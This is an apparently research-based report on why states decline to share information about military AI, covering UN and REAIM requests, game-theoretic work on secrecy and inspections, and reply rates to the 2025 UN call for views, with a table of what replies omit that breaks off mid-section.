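# Why states decline to share information about AI internationally

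## What states are asked to share, and five reasons they may decline

On 12 February 2025 the United Nations asked every member state for its views on artificial intelligence (AI) in the military domain, and most had not replied by the deadline two months later.

Military AI covers much more than weapons. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) lists uses including intelligence analysis, support for commanders' decisions, supply and maintenance, training, and autonomy in drones. Governments want to know how other governments use military AI because an army that cannot tell what its neighbour's systems do, or who supervises them, may mistake a malfunction for an attack. This risk has led to interest in confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as exchanging information, that states take to reduce mistrust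 between them. International bodies, summits and individual governments now ask states about their military AI fairly often, but most states say little or do not answer.

Some states must be declining because they want to keep certain kinds of information secret. But a government may also stay silent because nobody there is responsible for replying, because a law or contract forbids an answer, because it dislikes the forum, or because it sees nothing to gain. Silence looks the same from outside whatever the reason, so telling the reasons apart requires looking at what else the state did, such as whether it told its allies or answered a similar question elsewhere.

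### The kinds of request

The 2025 request was a call for views, one of the least demanding kinds of request. It came from the UN General Assembly resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), which passed by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. States were asked what "opportunities and challenges" they thought military AI posed for peace and security, leaving aside lethal autonomous weapons. The replies are in an annex to the UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), and Argentina's shows how little a state needs to disclose in one. In about a page, Argentina names some uses it considers legitimate (logistics, intelligence processing, cyberdefence, training) and lists some risks, but mentions no system its own forces use. Much of what these calls collect is positions. For example, Stop Killer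 Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report* (2024), a campaign group's digest of replies to an earlier UN call on autonomous weapons, records that Argentina supports negotiating a binding treaty.

Omissions are easier to notice in a questionnaire than in essays that states write for themselves, because every state gets the same questions and a blank answer is visible. Argentina's *Questionnaire on the Legal Review Mechanisms of New Weapons* (2019), which it submitted to a group of government experts meeting in Geneva, concerned how states check a new weapon against international law.

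Some summit declarations contain a clause on sharing information. The main series of summits is Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in 2023, 2024 and 2026. The 2024 declaration, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, encourages states to exchange information on good practices and lessons learned. REAIM (2026) is more detailed and invites states to share their policies, their oversight arrangements and their methods for legal reviews and risk assessments, "where consistent with national security". The clause is voluntary, contains no date, and doesn't assign any office to collect what states send.

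Since the early 1990s, the UN has asked states to report their arms transfers each year to its Register of Conventional Arms. A state with nothing to report can say so in a "nil return", which distinguishes it from a state that has transfers but doesn't report them. Military AI has no such register. Persi Paoli and colleagues propose some parts of one: a mechanism for reporting incidents and near-misses, and advance notice of certain exercises or deployments that involve AI.

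On the civilian side, AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models, belong to an international network through which they mostly share methods. The British institute lists ten members, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union (UK AISI, 2026). The members dropped "safety" from the network's name after a meeting in San Diego, and the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on measurement. In one joint exercise, Britain, Singapore and Japan led the others in working out how to test AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks) for problems such as fraud and leaks of sensitive information, according to the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,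 Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, from the US standards agency NIST, announces a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated testing.

The last kind of request is a private one between two governments. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua, China's state news agency, confirmed the agreement in *Urgent* (2026). The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But it was unclear at the time which incidents would count or what each side would have to report, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A channel like this can carry facts that no government would put in a UN annex, but it can also go unused.

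### How sensitive the information is

What a state loses by answering a question depends on the subject. Sharing published policy is harmless, since a ministry that has already put its AI strategy on a website loses nothing by sending it to Geneva. Many governments have published such a strategy or soon will. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) lists eight national AI strategies that came up in regional consultations with states during 2025, including those of Ghana, India and Viet Nam, although some are general documents that touch on the armed forces only by extension.

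Review and testing procedures come next. They cover how a ministry's lawyers examine a new system and what tests it must pass before troops may use it. An outsider can learn from them how careful the ministry is, but not much about how well the system fights. The 2026 REAIM clause goes no further than this, since it lists only policies and procedures.

Information about incidents is more sensitive, because a state that reports a malfunction admits that the system exists, that somebody used it and that it failed, and may face embarrassment and liability. States are still interested in incident reporting. Afina writes that participants in the consultations explored it as a confidence-building measure, using cyber security and shipping as models.

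Capabilities are what a system can do, such as how fast it finds targets or how many drones it can direct at once. A rival can plan around such facts or try to match them. States still sometimes advertise a capability to deter rivals. Known weaknesses are the most sensitive information of all. If a model misreads vehicles under a certain kind of netting, that fact is more useful to an enemy than any strategy document, and a state can safely release it only after fixing the problem.

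The ranking is rough, and its steps overlap. An incident report detailed enough for other armies to learn from also reveals some of the military's weaknesses. Still, the ranking gives a first check on any claim that secrecy explains a refusal. A state that publishes its policy and describes its reviews but withholds performance data is behaving as a state concerned with secrecy would. If a state won't forward a document that is already on its own website, secrecy is a poor explanation and there is probably another reason.

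### Forms of not taking part

A late reply differs from no reply because it shows that the government was willing to release the material but had trouble producing it on time. The Australian Government's *Australia's Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report* (2025) is dated 7 August 2025, nearly four months after the deadline. Late replies go into a public library with the others, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), so counting only the replies in the printed annex overstates how many states didn't reply.

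A partial answer leaves out the sensitive items. These omissions are hard to spot because an outsider seldom knows what a full answer would have contained. The answer may even be complete under the terms of the request. A state that withholds performance data under a clause reading "where consistent with national security" has done everything REAIM invited it to do, because the clause leaves that judgement to the state.

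Refusing to endorse a text is also different from withholding information, though people often confuse the two. An endorsement expresses support for some wording and transfers no information by itself. India, Mexico and New Zealand all answered the UN's 2025 call on time, but none of them is among the 45 states that Spain's Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists as endorsing the latest REAIM text. Canada and Kenya are on that list but had not replied to the UN by the deadline. In a single document, Argentina sent the UN its views and noted for the record that it had dissociated itself from the Pact for the Future, an agreement cited in the resolution behind the request. Afina, who attended all five consultations, found that many states that had not endorsed the 2024 REAIM declaration kept coming back to the discussions, and concluded that non-endorsement did not necessarily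 reflect a lack of will to engage.

A state may also refuse to join a forum at all. This closes off one route for sharing information, though the same state may talk freely elsewhere. Not every absence is a refusal. Participants told Afina about trouble with visas, and some wanted to know how the hosts decided whom to invite.

### The five reasons

Strategic secrecy means withholding information because a state thinks its rivals' ignorance gives it a military or political advantage. The model with the netting problem is a clear example. A few states in the 2025 consultations took a broader view, arguing that certain topics are too sensitive for policy circles and should be left to defence officials. These states still wanted militaries to talk to each other. There is a separate theory of when keeping such secrets helps a state and when it backfires.

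A government may decline because it lacks capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, data and settled policy it needs before it can answer. Afina reports that some governments had no ministry formally responsible for military AI. A foreign ministry in such a government has nobody to forward the questions to. Afina also reports that parallel invitations to different ministries of the same government had at times set them at odds.

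A legal bar is a law, contract or agreement that forbids officials to release information they might otherwise share. Contracts may matter as much as secrecy laws, because most of the states in the consultations expected to buy military AI from abroad. If one of them bought a decision-support tool under a contract that kept the supplier's test results confidential, its officials would have no right to share those results even if they wanted to.

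Diplomatic objection means declining because of the forum, the sponsors, the wording or the precedent, rather than because of the information itself. Several Latin American states objected to a passage on nuclear weapons in the 2024 REAIM declaration because they feared it could legitimise weapons their region has long campaigned to prohibit. Other states thought the initiative was too Western-led, or wanted such talks to stay inside the UN. A government that objects to something generally wants others to know, so there is usually evidence of it. Diplomatic objection doesn't explain some silences well, since a state that voted for the 2025 call for views is very unlikely to have stayed quiet because it objected to being asked.

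The fifth reason is low expected benefit: replying takes effort and seems to bring the state nothing. Some Latin American and Caribbean participants pointed out that their region has no wars between states, and that their armed forces spend much of their time on work such as building airports. A government in that position might well see little benefit in having its reply published in a UN annex. But Chile, El Salvador, Mexico and Peru all replied, so these circumstances alone don't determine whether a state shares information.

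In practice, several reasons apply at once. For example, a ministry might run a classified AI programme and have nobody assigned to answer international requests. Appointing someone would not produce a reply, because the programme would still be classified, and declassifying it would not either if there were still nobody to respond. Since each reason is enough to prevent a reply, removing only one makes no difference that an outsider can see. An observer who sees it removed may wrongly conclude that it was never a reason.

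One reason can also lead to another. Secrecy inside a government keeps the diplomats who draft replies from knowing what the army has, which looks like a lack of expertise. A ministry that expects no benefit won't pay for staff. And a secrecy law often exists because an earlier government chose secrecy for strategic reasons.

There are three obvious ways to try to get the state to answer. The first is to offer confidentiality. According to UNODA's *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025*, 33 delegates discussed military AI in July 2025 under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The second is to offer practical help. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, wrote a briefing note to help states prepare their replies to the 2025 call. The third is to move the question to a different forum.

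These tests are fairly crude. A state that stays silent after receiving a briefing note may still lack capacity, because the note doesn't give it more officials. The Chatham House rule protects the speaker's identity but not the information, so it doesn't reassure a government whose rival is in the room. Within these limits, each reason predicts a different pattern of behaviour.

| Reason | Which states decline | What they omit | Do allies get it? | What would bring an answer |
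|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic secrecy | Those with military AI worth hiding and a rival to hide it from | Capabilities and weaknesses; policy still goes out | Often, in part | Confidentiality, if rivals are absent; a forum of allies; practical help does nothing |
| Lack of capacity | Those with few staff or no settled policy, with or without rivals | Everything, harmless items included; or the reply comes late | Little more than anyone else | Practical help; confidentiality and a new forum do nothing |
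| Legal bar | Those with strict secrecy laws, restrictive contracts or other states' data | The same protected items in every forum | Only where an agreement allows it | Confidentiality, if the law provides for it; otherwise a waiver or a new law |
| Diplomatic objection | Those in dispute with the sponsor or the wording, often in groups | Everything in that forum, even published policy | Yes, and perhaps rivals too, elsewhere | A change of forum or wording; practical help does nothing |
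| Low expected benefit | Those with little military AI or little stake in the forum | Whatever takes work to prepare | Yes, if the ally offers something in return | Practical help, if it cuts the cost enough; a forum that gives something back |

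## Why keeping AI capabilities secret can pay, and when it does not

Two rival states would often both be better off if each knew how strong the other was, yet they rarely tell each other. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gave an influential explanation of why, and later work on the same problem dealt with inspections and secret weapons. This research gives a fairly good idea of what a state would hide about its AI, what it would release, and what harm the secrecy would do, though none of it was about AI.

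### Why rivals do not just tell each other the truth

Fearon starts from the fact that war is wasteful, because the two states could have agreed to the same settlement without losing money and lives. Suppose they are dividing $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If both think the odds are even, each expects $30 from fighting (half of 100, less 20), and both prefer any split that gives each side more than $30. But if each side is certain it would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 can give both that much.

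Fully rational leaders with the same information should agree about the odds, so Fearon traces this kind of disagreement to private information, such as a war plan or the real quality of an army. The two sides could end it by sharing what they know, but a simple model shows why they may not. State A decides how much disputed territory to seize, and state B then decides whether to accept the loss or fight. A doesn't know how bad a war would be for B, so it may seize so much that B fights.

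If B can make an announcement first without giving anything up, it will say whatever leads A to take the least, whether or not it is willing to fight. A knows this and ignores the announcement, so the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. B can become more believable by doing something expensive that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops, but mobilising can also make war more likely.

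States exaggerate their strength to deter others or win concessions, and they conceal it when the truth would help an enemy prepare. Fearon's example of concealment is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better spies and knew how much a decade of reform had improved its army. It might have won concessions over Korea and Manchuria by convincing the Russians of its strength. But the Russians had no reason to believe a claim of strength, and proving it would have meant explaining how Japan planned to win, which would have made winning less likely. Britain, which had recently become Japan's ally, had a better idea of Japanese strength. Fearon offers this part of the argument only as plausible, and says that nobody had yet worked out the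 theory behind it.

A government risks little by making a general claim in reply to a UN questionnaire, so if it says its military AI is modest and well supervised, a rival has little reason to believe it. If the government adds details to be more convincing, the rival may use them. Fearon's argument therefore supports both secrecy and low expected benefit as explanations for why states decline to share information, since a reply that nobody believes does little for the state that sends it. The argument applies only to states with a dispute they might fight over, and many of the states that receive these requests have none.

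### Inspections that show too much

Arms races are expensive, so states should want agreements to limit them, and a state that doubts its rival's word could use inspections to catch cheating. But inspectors also learn other things, such as where a base is vulnerable, as *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains.

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states, A and B, and runs over many rounds. In each round, A either makes B a peaceful offer or takes a costly step, such as attacking B or building up its own arms. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer, and then whether to invest secretly in new arms. The investment costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher if B allows monitoring. Monitoring may also improve A's chances in a war.

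The two states can make a deal in which B doesn't arm and A gives it better terms in return. The deal has to meet two requirements. Under the transparency requirement, B must expect to lose at least as much by cheating as it would gain:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

The right-hand side is B's expected gain. *G* is how much better off B would be with the new arms than under punishment, and B gets it only if the investment succeeds. The left-hand side is B's expected loss. *S* is the value the deal creates, and B loses it if the new arms appear or if A detects a failed attempt. δ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. Better monitoring makes the left-hand side larger, so there is a minimum level of monitoring that will deter B from cheating.

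The security requirement sets a maximum on how much monitoring can reveal. If A learns too much, it gains more by using that information to attack B than by keeping the deal. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency-security trade-off. If inspectors could learn only whether B was arming, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

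States can sometimes check that others are keeping an agreement without inspecting them. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and which spies and newspapers could follow. They didn't agree to limit aircraft or armies. A factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers, so any limit on air forces would have required inspections, and Britain and the United States thought inspections would expose too much.

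Most requests for information about military AI involve far less than an inspection, so the trade-off gives a state little reason to refuse them. The trade-off becomes serious when a rival wants proof of what a system can do. Voluntary reports fall between these extremes. Coe and Vaynman note that even from these, readers can infer things the state left out. For example, a list of the conditions under which an army tests its drones suggests where it expects to fly them.

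### Secrets worth revealing

Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states have more reason to reveal secret capabilities than much of the academic literature assumed. They look at capabilities that may stop working once the adversary knows about them. For example, a way of disabling the enemy's missiles through a software flaw may stop working because the enemy can fix the flaw, whereas a new tank still works after the enemy has read about it.

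In this theory, a state with such a capability either reveals it for political advantage or conceals it for use in war. The choice depends on whether the state has other ways to do the same thing and how easily the adversary could respond. A state should conceal a capability if it is the only way to do something important and the adversary could easily counter it. It can reveal a capability without losing much if it has substitutes and the adversary would need years to counter it. The other combinations are harder to predict.

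Whether to reveal a capability also depends on timing, as Long explained in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an episode of the journal International Security's podcast. In a major war, a state uses what it has. In a crisis, revealing a capability may prevent a war, but the adversary can then fix the vulnerability and reopen the dispute two years later. Long thinks revealing is most useful in a long peacetime rivalry, when it can influence what the other side decides to build.

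The main evidence is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s, this tracking gave the United States a warning of major war that it could hardly get any other way, and officials expected the Soviets to fix the weakness if they found out. The United States kept the tracking secret until a spy ring in its navy revealed it. The Soviets then built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines close to home. By the 1980s, the Americans had recovered some of their tracking ability and believed the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines even if they knew they were being tracked. Admirals then discussed the subject fairly openly before Congress. This is good evidence for the theory because the level of secrecy changed while the countries and the type of capability stayed the same. But it is one case, and other aspects of the rivalry also changed in those twenty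 years.

States can also reveal that something works without revealing how. Green and Long's earlier *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) describes how the United States apparently did this in the 1980s, letting the Soviets see that stealth aircraft were real while feeding them false details. A defence ministry could similarly announce that its AI finds drones in bad weather without naming the sensors or the model. Even a secretive state may therefore say a good deal about its AI.

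### How AI changes the value of a secret

AI methods are easier to copy than those behind most military technology. An army that learns how its rival trained a target-recognition model may be able to do the same within months if it has the data and the chips, whereas a navy that learns its rival has a quiet submarine still has to design and build one. Green and Long's theory is mainly about countermeasures, but Allison, Herzog and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2020), an exchange about the theory in the same journal, discusses the risk that technology spreads.

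Easy copying gives a state more reason to keep secret anything that improves performance, but not safety methods, which it may want its rivals to have. If one army copies another's procedure for stopping a malfunctioning drone, both are less likely to end up in an accidental war. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about AI companies in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. They write that research on making models safer is largely separate from research on making them more capable, and that companies often publish safety tests while keeping other work to themselves.

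The strongest reason for secrecy about AI is that an enemy can exploit a disclosed weakness until the owner fixes it. Ordinary software may be quick to fix because, as Long points out, a fix can be just a few changed lines of code and an update. Flaws in machine-learning models can last longer, because they come from what the model learned in training and there may be no particular line to change. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, add that ministries and allied governments that rely on the same vendors or related models may share the same failures. A government that disclosed its own failures could then expose its allies as well.

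Software is also hard to observe from outside, which is why Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships. Military AI is likewise hard to observe, since a satellite photograph of a drone doesn't show which model is running on it. Civilian uses add to the difficulty, because a model that sorts satellite images for farmers may also sort them for an army. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, note that almost all technology has both kinds of use to some degree. An outsider would therefore need deep access to check a claim about military AI, and that access would expose other secrets. The case for secrecy about capabilities is stronger as a result, because they are easy to hide and honest statements about them are hard to prove. But rivals also have few other sources, so any information they do believe is worth more to them.

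Rapid progress mostly weakens the case for secrecy. If an army replaces its model every year, test results for the old one soon stop being useful to an enemy. Some information stays useful longer, since a new model trained on much the same data may share some of the old one's faults. If rivals can also retrain their systems quickly, they can respond quickly to anything a state reveals, which in Green and Long's theory is a reason to keep it hidden while it is new. A state that worried only about its rivals would probably keep current information secret and release older information after a delay. If a state won't discuss even systems it retired years ago, something other than concern about rivals is probably stopping it.

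### An example with invented numbers

In an example with invented numbers, a government decides separately whether to share each of three items: its policy on military AI, its test procedures and its data on failures. Sharing each item would reassure other states by the same amount, which is worth 6 units to the government.

| Item | Value of reassurance | Cost of exposure | Net value | Decision |
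|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 6 | 0.5 | 5.5 | Share |
| Test procedures | 6 | 3 | 3 | Share |
| Failure data | 6 | 9 | −3 | Withhold |

The government shares its policy and test procedures but withholds the failure data, so secrecy alone leads to a partial answer that leaves out the most sensitive information. Fear of exposure would keep the government silent only if revealing even the policy did more than 6 units of harm, which is hard to believe.

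Other changes could easily lead the government to share nothing. If rivals don't believe anything it tells them, reassurance might be worth 0.4 units instead of 6, and no item would be worth sharing. If the ministry had nobody to write the reply, and finding someone would reduce the payoff by another 6 units per item, it would again send nothing. The first reason is low expected benefit and the second is lack of capacity. The government has no more to hide than before in either case.

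Exposure can also become less harmful. If the government fixed the faults and waited a year, releasing the failure data might do 4 units of harm instead of 9, and the government would then share everything.

Secrecy can still lead a government not to reply at all if rivals could learn something from a gap in its answers. A rival that sees answers about policy and testing but a blank under failures may conclude that there were serious failures. The two answers are worth 8.5 units together, so if that conclusion would harm the government by more than 8.5 units, it does better not to reply. A government can mostly avoid this problem by refusing to comment on failures whether or not there have been any, so that rivals learn nothing from a blank. The national-security exemption in the REAIM clause also helps, because it leads readers to expect gaps. Secrecy alone can therefore explain a partial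 answer, but complete silence needs a further explanation.

### What secrecy costs the state that keeps it

A weapon that nobody knows about doesn't deter anyone. Green and Long illustrate this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if the country comes under nuclear attack, but hasn't yet told anyone. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said his department would reveal some capabilities to deter and conceal others for use in war. A state that relies on military AI for deterrence therefore has a reason to talk about what that AI can do, though perhaps at an arms fair or a parade rather than in a UN annex.

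Secrecy also makes weapons harder to use well. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145*, warned that a secret weapon may perform badly because its operators never practise with it in realistic conditions. Green and Long describe a related problem in the American government, where very few people are allowed to see all the secret programmes, and those few are usually too senior and busy to plan around them. In war games, even classified ones, many players have to trust that certain weapons, which one wargamer called "magic pixie dust", exist and will work.

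Secrecy can do the most harm when rivals imagine that a state is hiding more than it is. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors at certain sites. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear for his own safety. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams. The disputed sites included his palaces and the offices of an agency that both hid weapons programmes and protected him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons. In 2002 US intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely on the basis of presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing them, and the invasion followed in 2003. Many people have argued instead that Iraq wanted to keep Iran guessing, but Coe and Vaynman cite research that found no evidence for this. Under either explanation,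 other governments misread what Iraq was hiding, and Saddam's government was overthrown as a result.

A state may also keep secrets to hide weakness. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. It thought these shortages, which the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard", were tolerable only while other countries didn't know about them. Officials worried especially that France, which Britain had promised to defend against a German attack, would stop relying on that promise if it saw how little Britain had.

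This makes it harder to identify secrecy from a state's behaviour. A government that hides strength often tells its allies something, as Japan seems to have done with Britain, but one that hides weakness may have to deceive its allies too, because they rely on it. So a state that tells its allies nothing about its military AI may lack capacity, but it may also be hiding that lack. A state hiding weakness could still publish an ambitious-sounding strategy, and would have good reason to do so.

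### What nuclear arms control shows about secrecy

States have shared information even about nuclear weapons, so secrecy does not rule out exchange altogether. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how states verified nuclear arms control agreements. Nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities and to admit inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union also told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. According to Baker, the strongest inspection systems have had no known major failures, though weaker early systems missed some secret facilities.

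States accepted inspections partly because negotiators found ways to limit what inspectors could see. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviets refused, and the Americans later realised they couldn't accept such inspections of their own factories either. In the second round of talks, American negotiators proposed inspections at only one production facility. They also devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the facility was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both sides accepted a treaty along these lines in 1987.

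Coe and Vaynman report that the Soviet leaders also changed their minds about why their own military objected to inspections. The leaders came to think that the officers were mainly covering up waste and incompetence, and that inspections would embarrass the armed forces without much affecting the balance of power. This is a good reason to be careful when a ministry cites national security for not answering, since even the head of a government may not know whether that is the real reason.

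For AI, Baker suggests using mechanisms on the chips themselves to check compliance with agreements on training large models. Inspectors would confirm that a data centre was following the rules without reading its data or software. Baker thinks the secrecy problem would then be no worse than the one states managed in nuclear arms control, provided that researchers first develop secure and affordable inspection methods. That condition is demanding, and the proposal covers only training in data centres, not what an army does with a finished model on a drone, where there may be few chips to count and many military secrets nearby.

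An outside body could also check whether a state had complied and report only the result. In principle this removes the trade-off, because the rival never sees the underlying information. But both sides have to trust the outside body, and the CIA's reported use of the Iraq inspections gives them reason for doubt.

The nuclear cases show that enemies can share sensitive information, but not that states will answer a questionnaire about AI. A government that opened its missile sites got access to its rival's sites in return, along with limits on the rival's missiles, while a government that describes its AI to the UN may get nothing comparable. The cases also suggest starting with limited disclosure. Nuclear inspections covered research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their more important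 long-range ones. For military AI, the equivalent would be to exchange policies and testing methods before failure data.

### Evidence from AI in foreign policy

Pozniak and Sania's July 2026 paper applies the secrecy argument directly to AI. The paper is about how to test the AI systems that governments use for foreign policy, including diplomacy, sanctions and the use of force. Pozniak and Sania write that states have "strategic reasons to conceal the tasks, data, models, and evaluation standards" they use in diplomatic, intelligence and security work. The claim fits the theories above, but they offer no data for it and cite no source at that point. They infer it from how sensitive the work is and how states compete.

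The paper's data cover how often research evaluates AI on foreign policy, not whether secrecy pays. A screening of the titles and abstracts (or titles alone) of 79,954 records of research on AI and related subjects, published from 2018 to April 2026, found only 12 papers, about 0.015%, that did so. Five dealt with real-world questions such as territorial disputes or the risk that a model will escalate a conflict, and the other seven mostly used strategy games such as *Diplomacy*.

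This shows that the public literature is small, but not why. Secrecy could be one cause, since researchers can't test systems they don't know about. But there would also be few papers if academics found the subject hard to measure, and Pozniak and Sania say that the right answer to a diplomatic problem is hard to settle. They also mention vendors' contracts as a reason for silence and acknowledge that governments may be running classified tests. To find out whether secrecy is the cause, a researcher would have to compare what the same government discloses about harmless uses, such as translating press reports, and sensitive ones, such as preparing for negotiations. If it discloses neither, strategic secrecy is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

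## Which states have answered requests about military AI

Only 31 of the UN's 193 member states, or 16%, answered its 2025 call for views on military AI by the deadline. Seven of the 31 have nuclear weapons, including China, Russia and Israel, and these seven have far more military secrets than most of the states that missed the deadline. Secrecy is therefore unlikely to be the main reason states didn't reply, though it may explain some of what the replies left out.

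### Who replied to the UN

UNODA gave states a little over eight weeks to reply, from 12 February to 11 April 2025. Iran was the only state to reply before April, and 19 of the 31 states that replied dated their replies 11 April. Since so many finished on the last day, others probably just missed it, so the figure of 16% partly reflects whether states met the deadline.

At least three governments, those of Australia, Canada and the United States, replied too late for the printed annex. Australia's reply came in August. The US submission is undated but gives a figure for March 2025, so officials must have finished it that month or later. None of these governments is short of experts, but Australia and Canada were in the middle of election campaigns on 11 April and the United States had a new administration, which may have delayed approval.

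The European Union sent a reply, and nine of its 27 members also replied separately. The other 18 may have thought the EU's reply covered the subject. If those 18 count as having answered, the total rises to 49 states, or 25%. For a country like Luxembourg, a separate reply repeating the EU's position would have taken work and added little, which is a mild case of low expected benefit.

Few states can have stayed silent because they disliked the question, since half of those that proposed it also missed the eight-week deadline. UNODA lists 22 original sponsors of the resolution that requested the views. Of the 11 that missed the deadline, five were EU members and the other six were Brazil, Canada, Kenya, the Philippines, Türkiye and the United States. Kenya had also co-hosted the 2024 REAIM summit, so its government included people who knew the subject well.

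Some of the governments that objected replied on time. Iran and Russia both said in their replies that they dislike the phrase "responsible" use of military AI. A diplomatic objection can be a reason to answer a call for views, because a reply puts the complaint on the record.

The replies came mostly from richer regions. Fifteen of the 31 states are European, counting Russia, and five are from Latin America. Egypt was the only African state to reply on time. UNIDIR had tried to prevent this kind of imbalance with a briefing note, *AI in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025), which gave governments background on the subject, points to consider and suggested reading. Persi Paoli and Afina hoped that the replies would be geographically representative.

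This is only weak evidence about capacity, because nobody knows how many states would have replied without the note. It may have helped some of the smaller states that did answer, but many governments probably had no policy to send, and the note couldn't give them one. According to UNODA, the General Assembly had never considered military AI before its 2024 session. Diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons for over a decade, and New Zealand could refer readers to a paper on that subject that it had sent the year before. A government without an existing position had to write one and get several ministries to agree to it.

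### The nuclear-armed states

Nuclear-armed states met the deadline for replies far more often than other states. China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom met it, while the United States and North Korea did not. That is seven of nine, or 78%, compared with 24 of the other 184 member states, or 13%. This is evidence against secrecy as the main reason for silence, since secrecy should make the states with the most to hide reply least often.

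Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states were among the 31 states that replied by the deadline. If the 31 had been chosen at random, they would have included seven or more nuclear-armed states only about once in 24,000 tries, so chance is not a serious explanation. The other two nuclear-armed states were among the 162 states that missed the deadline, and one of them replied later. Even if secrecy fully explained why those two missed it, it would not explain why the other 160 did.

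However, most nuclear-armed states are also large, and large states have more officials. Looking at the other members of the G20, a group of large economies, is one way to check whether this matters.

| Group | States | Replied on time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed states | 9 | 7 | 78% |
| Other G20 countries | 13 | 7 | 54% |
| All other UN members | 171 | 17 | 10% |
| Total | 193 | 31 | 16% |

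Large economies without nuclear weapons also replied much more often than everyone else. Germany, Japan, Indonesia and Mexico were among those that met the deadline. The top two rows cover few states, so the gap between 78% and 54% means little, but the drop to 10% is hard to dismiss and suggests that a state's size matters a great deal. A large state usually has disarmament specialists in its foreign ministry, some AI policy in its defence ministry, and enough staff to get the two ministries to agree on a text.

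Large states also have more at stake, because any future rules would apply to weapons they already own or are building. Those that want to stop or redirect the process therefore have good reason to reply. Russia used its reply to argue that an existing expert group in Geneva, which works by consensus, was the best place to discuss the subject. The United States argued that a new UN regulatory process would be inappropriate. Both later voted against follow-up measures. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that they opposed two resolutions that a General Assembly committee approved that November. The Assembly still scheduled informal exchanges among states in Geneva, according to UNODA.

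The comparison is evidence against secrecy being the main reason states don't reply, but it doesn't show that secrecy had no effect. Suppose that 95% of nuclear-armed states would reply if they had nothing to hide, because they have many staff and much at stake, and that secrecy cuts this to 78%. They would still reply six times as often as other states, so an outsider who saw only the totals would miss the effect.

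The request was also a poor test of states' willingness to share information, since even a secretive government had little reason to refuse to give its views. If the UN had asked each state to list its AI targeting systems and their error rates, the nuclear-armed states might have been the first to decline to answer.

Nuclear weapons are also an imperfect guide to which states have military AI worth hiding. Neither Türkiye nor Ukraine has them, but Türkiye sells armed drones to many countries and Ukraine is using AI in a war. Türkiye missed the deadline. Ukraine replied on time, as did Russia and Israel, which were also fighting wars. These three replied even though they probably had more reason than most states to keep their AI secret.

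### What the replies leave out

A government can reply and still leave out everything sensitive. The most useful details to look for in a reply are which AI systems the government says its forces use, how it tests or reviews them, and any incidents or failures. None of the 31 governments in the annex reports a failure of one of its own AI systems, and neither the United States nor Australia does so in its late reply.

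The replies differ more on systems and testing. The table covers six military powers or active participants in the debate, two small states, and the two governments that went furthest in naming equipment.

| Government | Systems in use that it names | What it says about its own testing and review |
|---|---|---|
| China | None | Nothing specific; proposes a testing and assessment system |
| Russia | None | Mentions a 2022 concept paper on AI weapons and legal training for troops |
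| Israel | None | Nothing specific; lists steps that states in general should take |
| India | None | Is developing an evaluation framework with five principles |
| United Kingdom | None | Cites published policies, including 2024 guidance for defence staff |
| Netherlands | None | Nothing specific; stresses testing before deployment |
| El Salvador | None | Nothing |
| Serbia | None | Nothing specific; wants the UN to define testing protocols |
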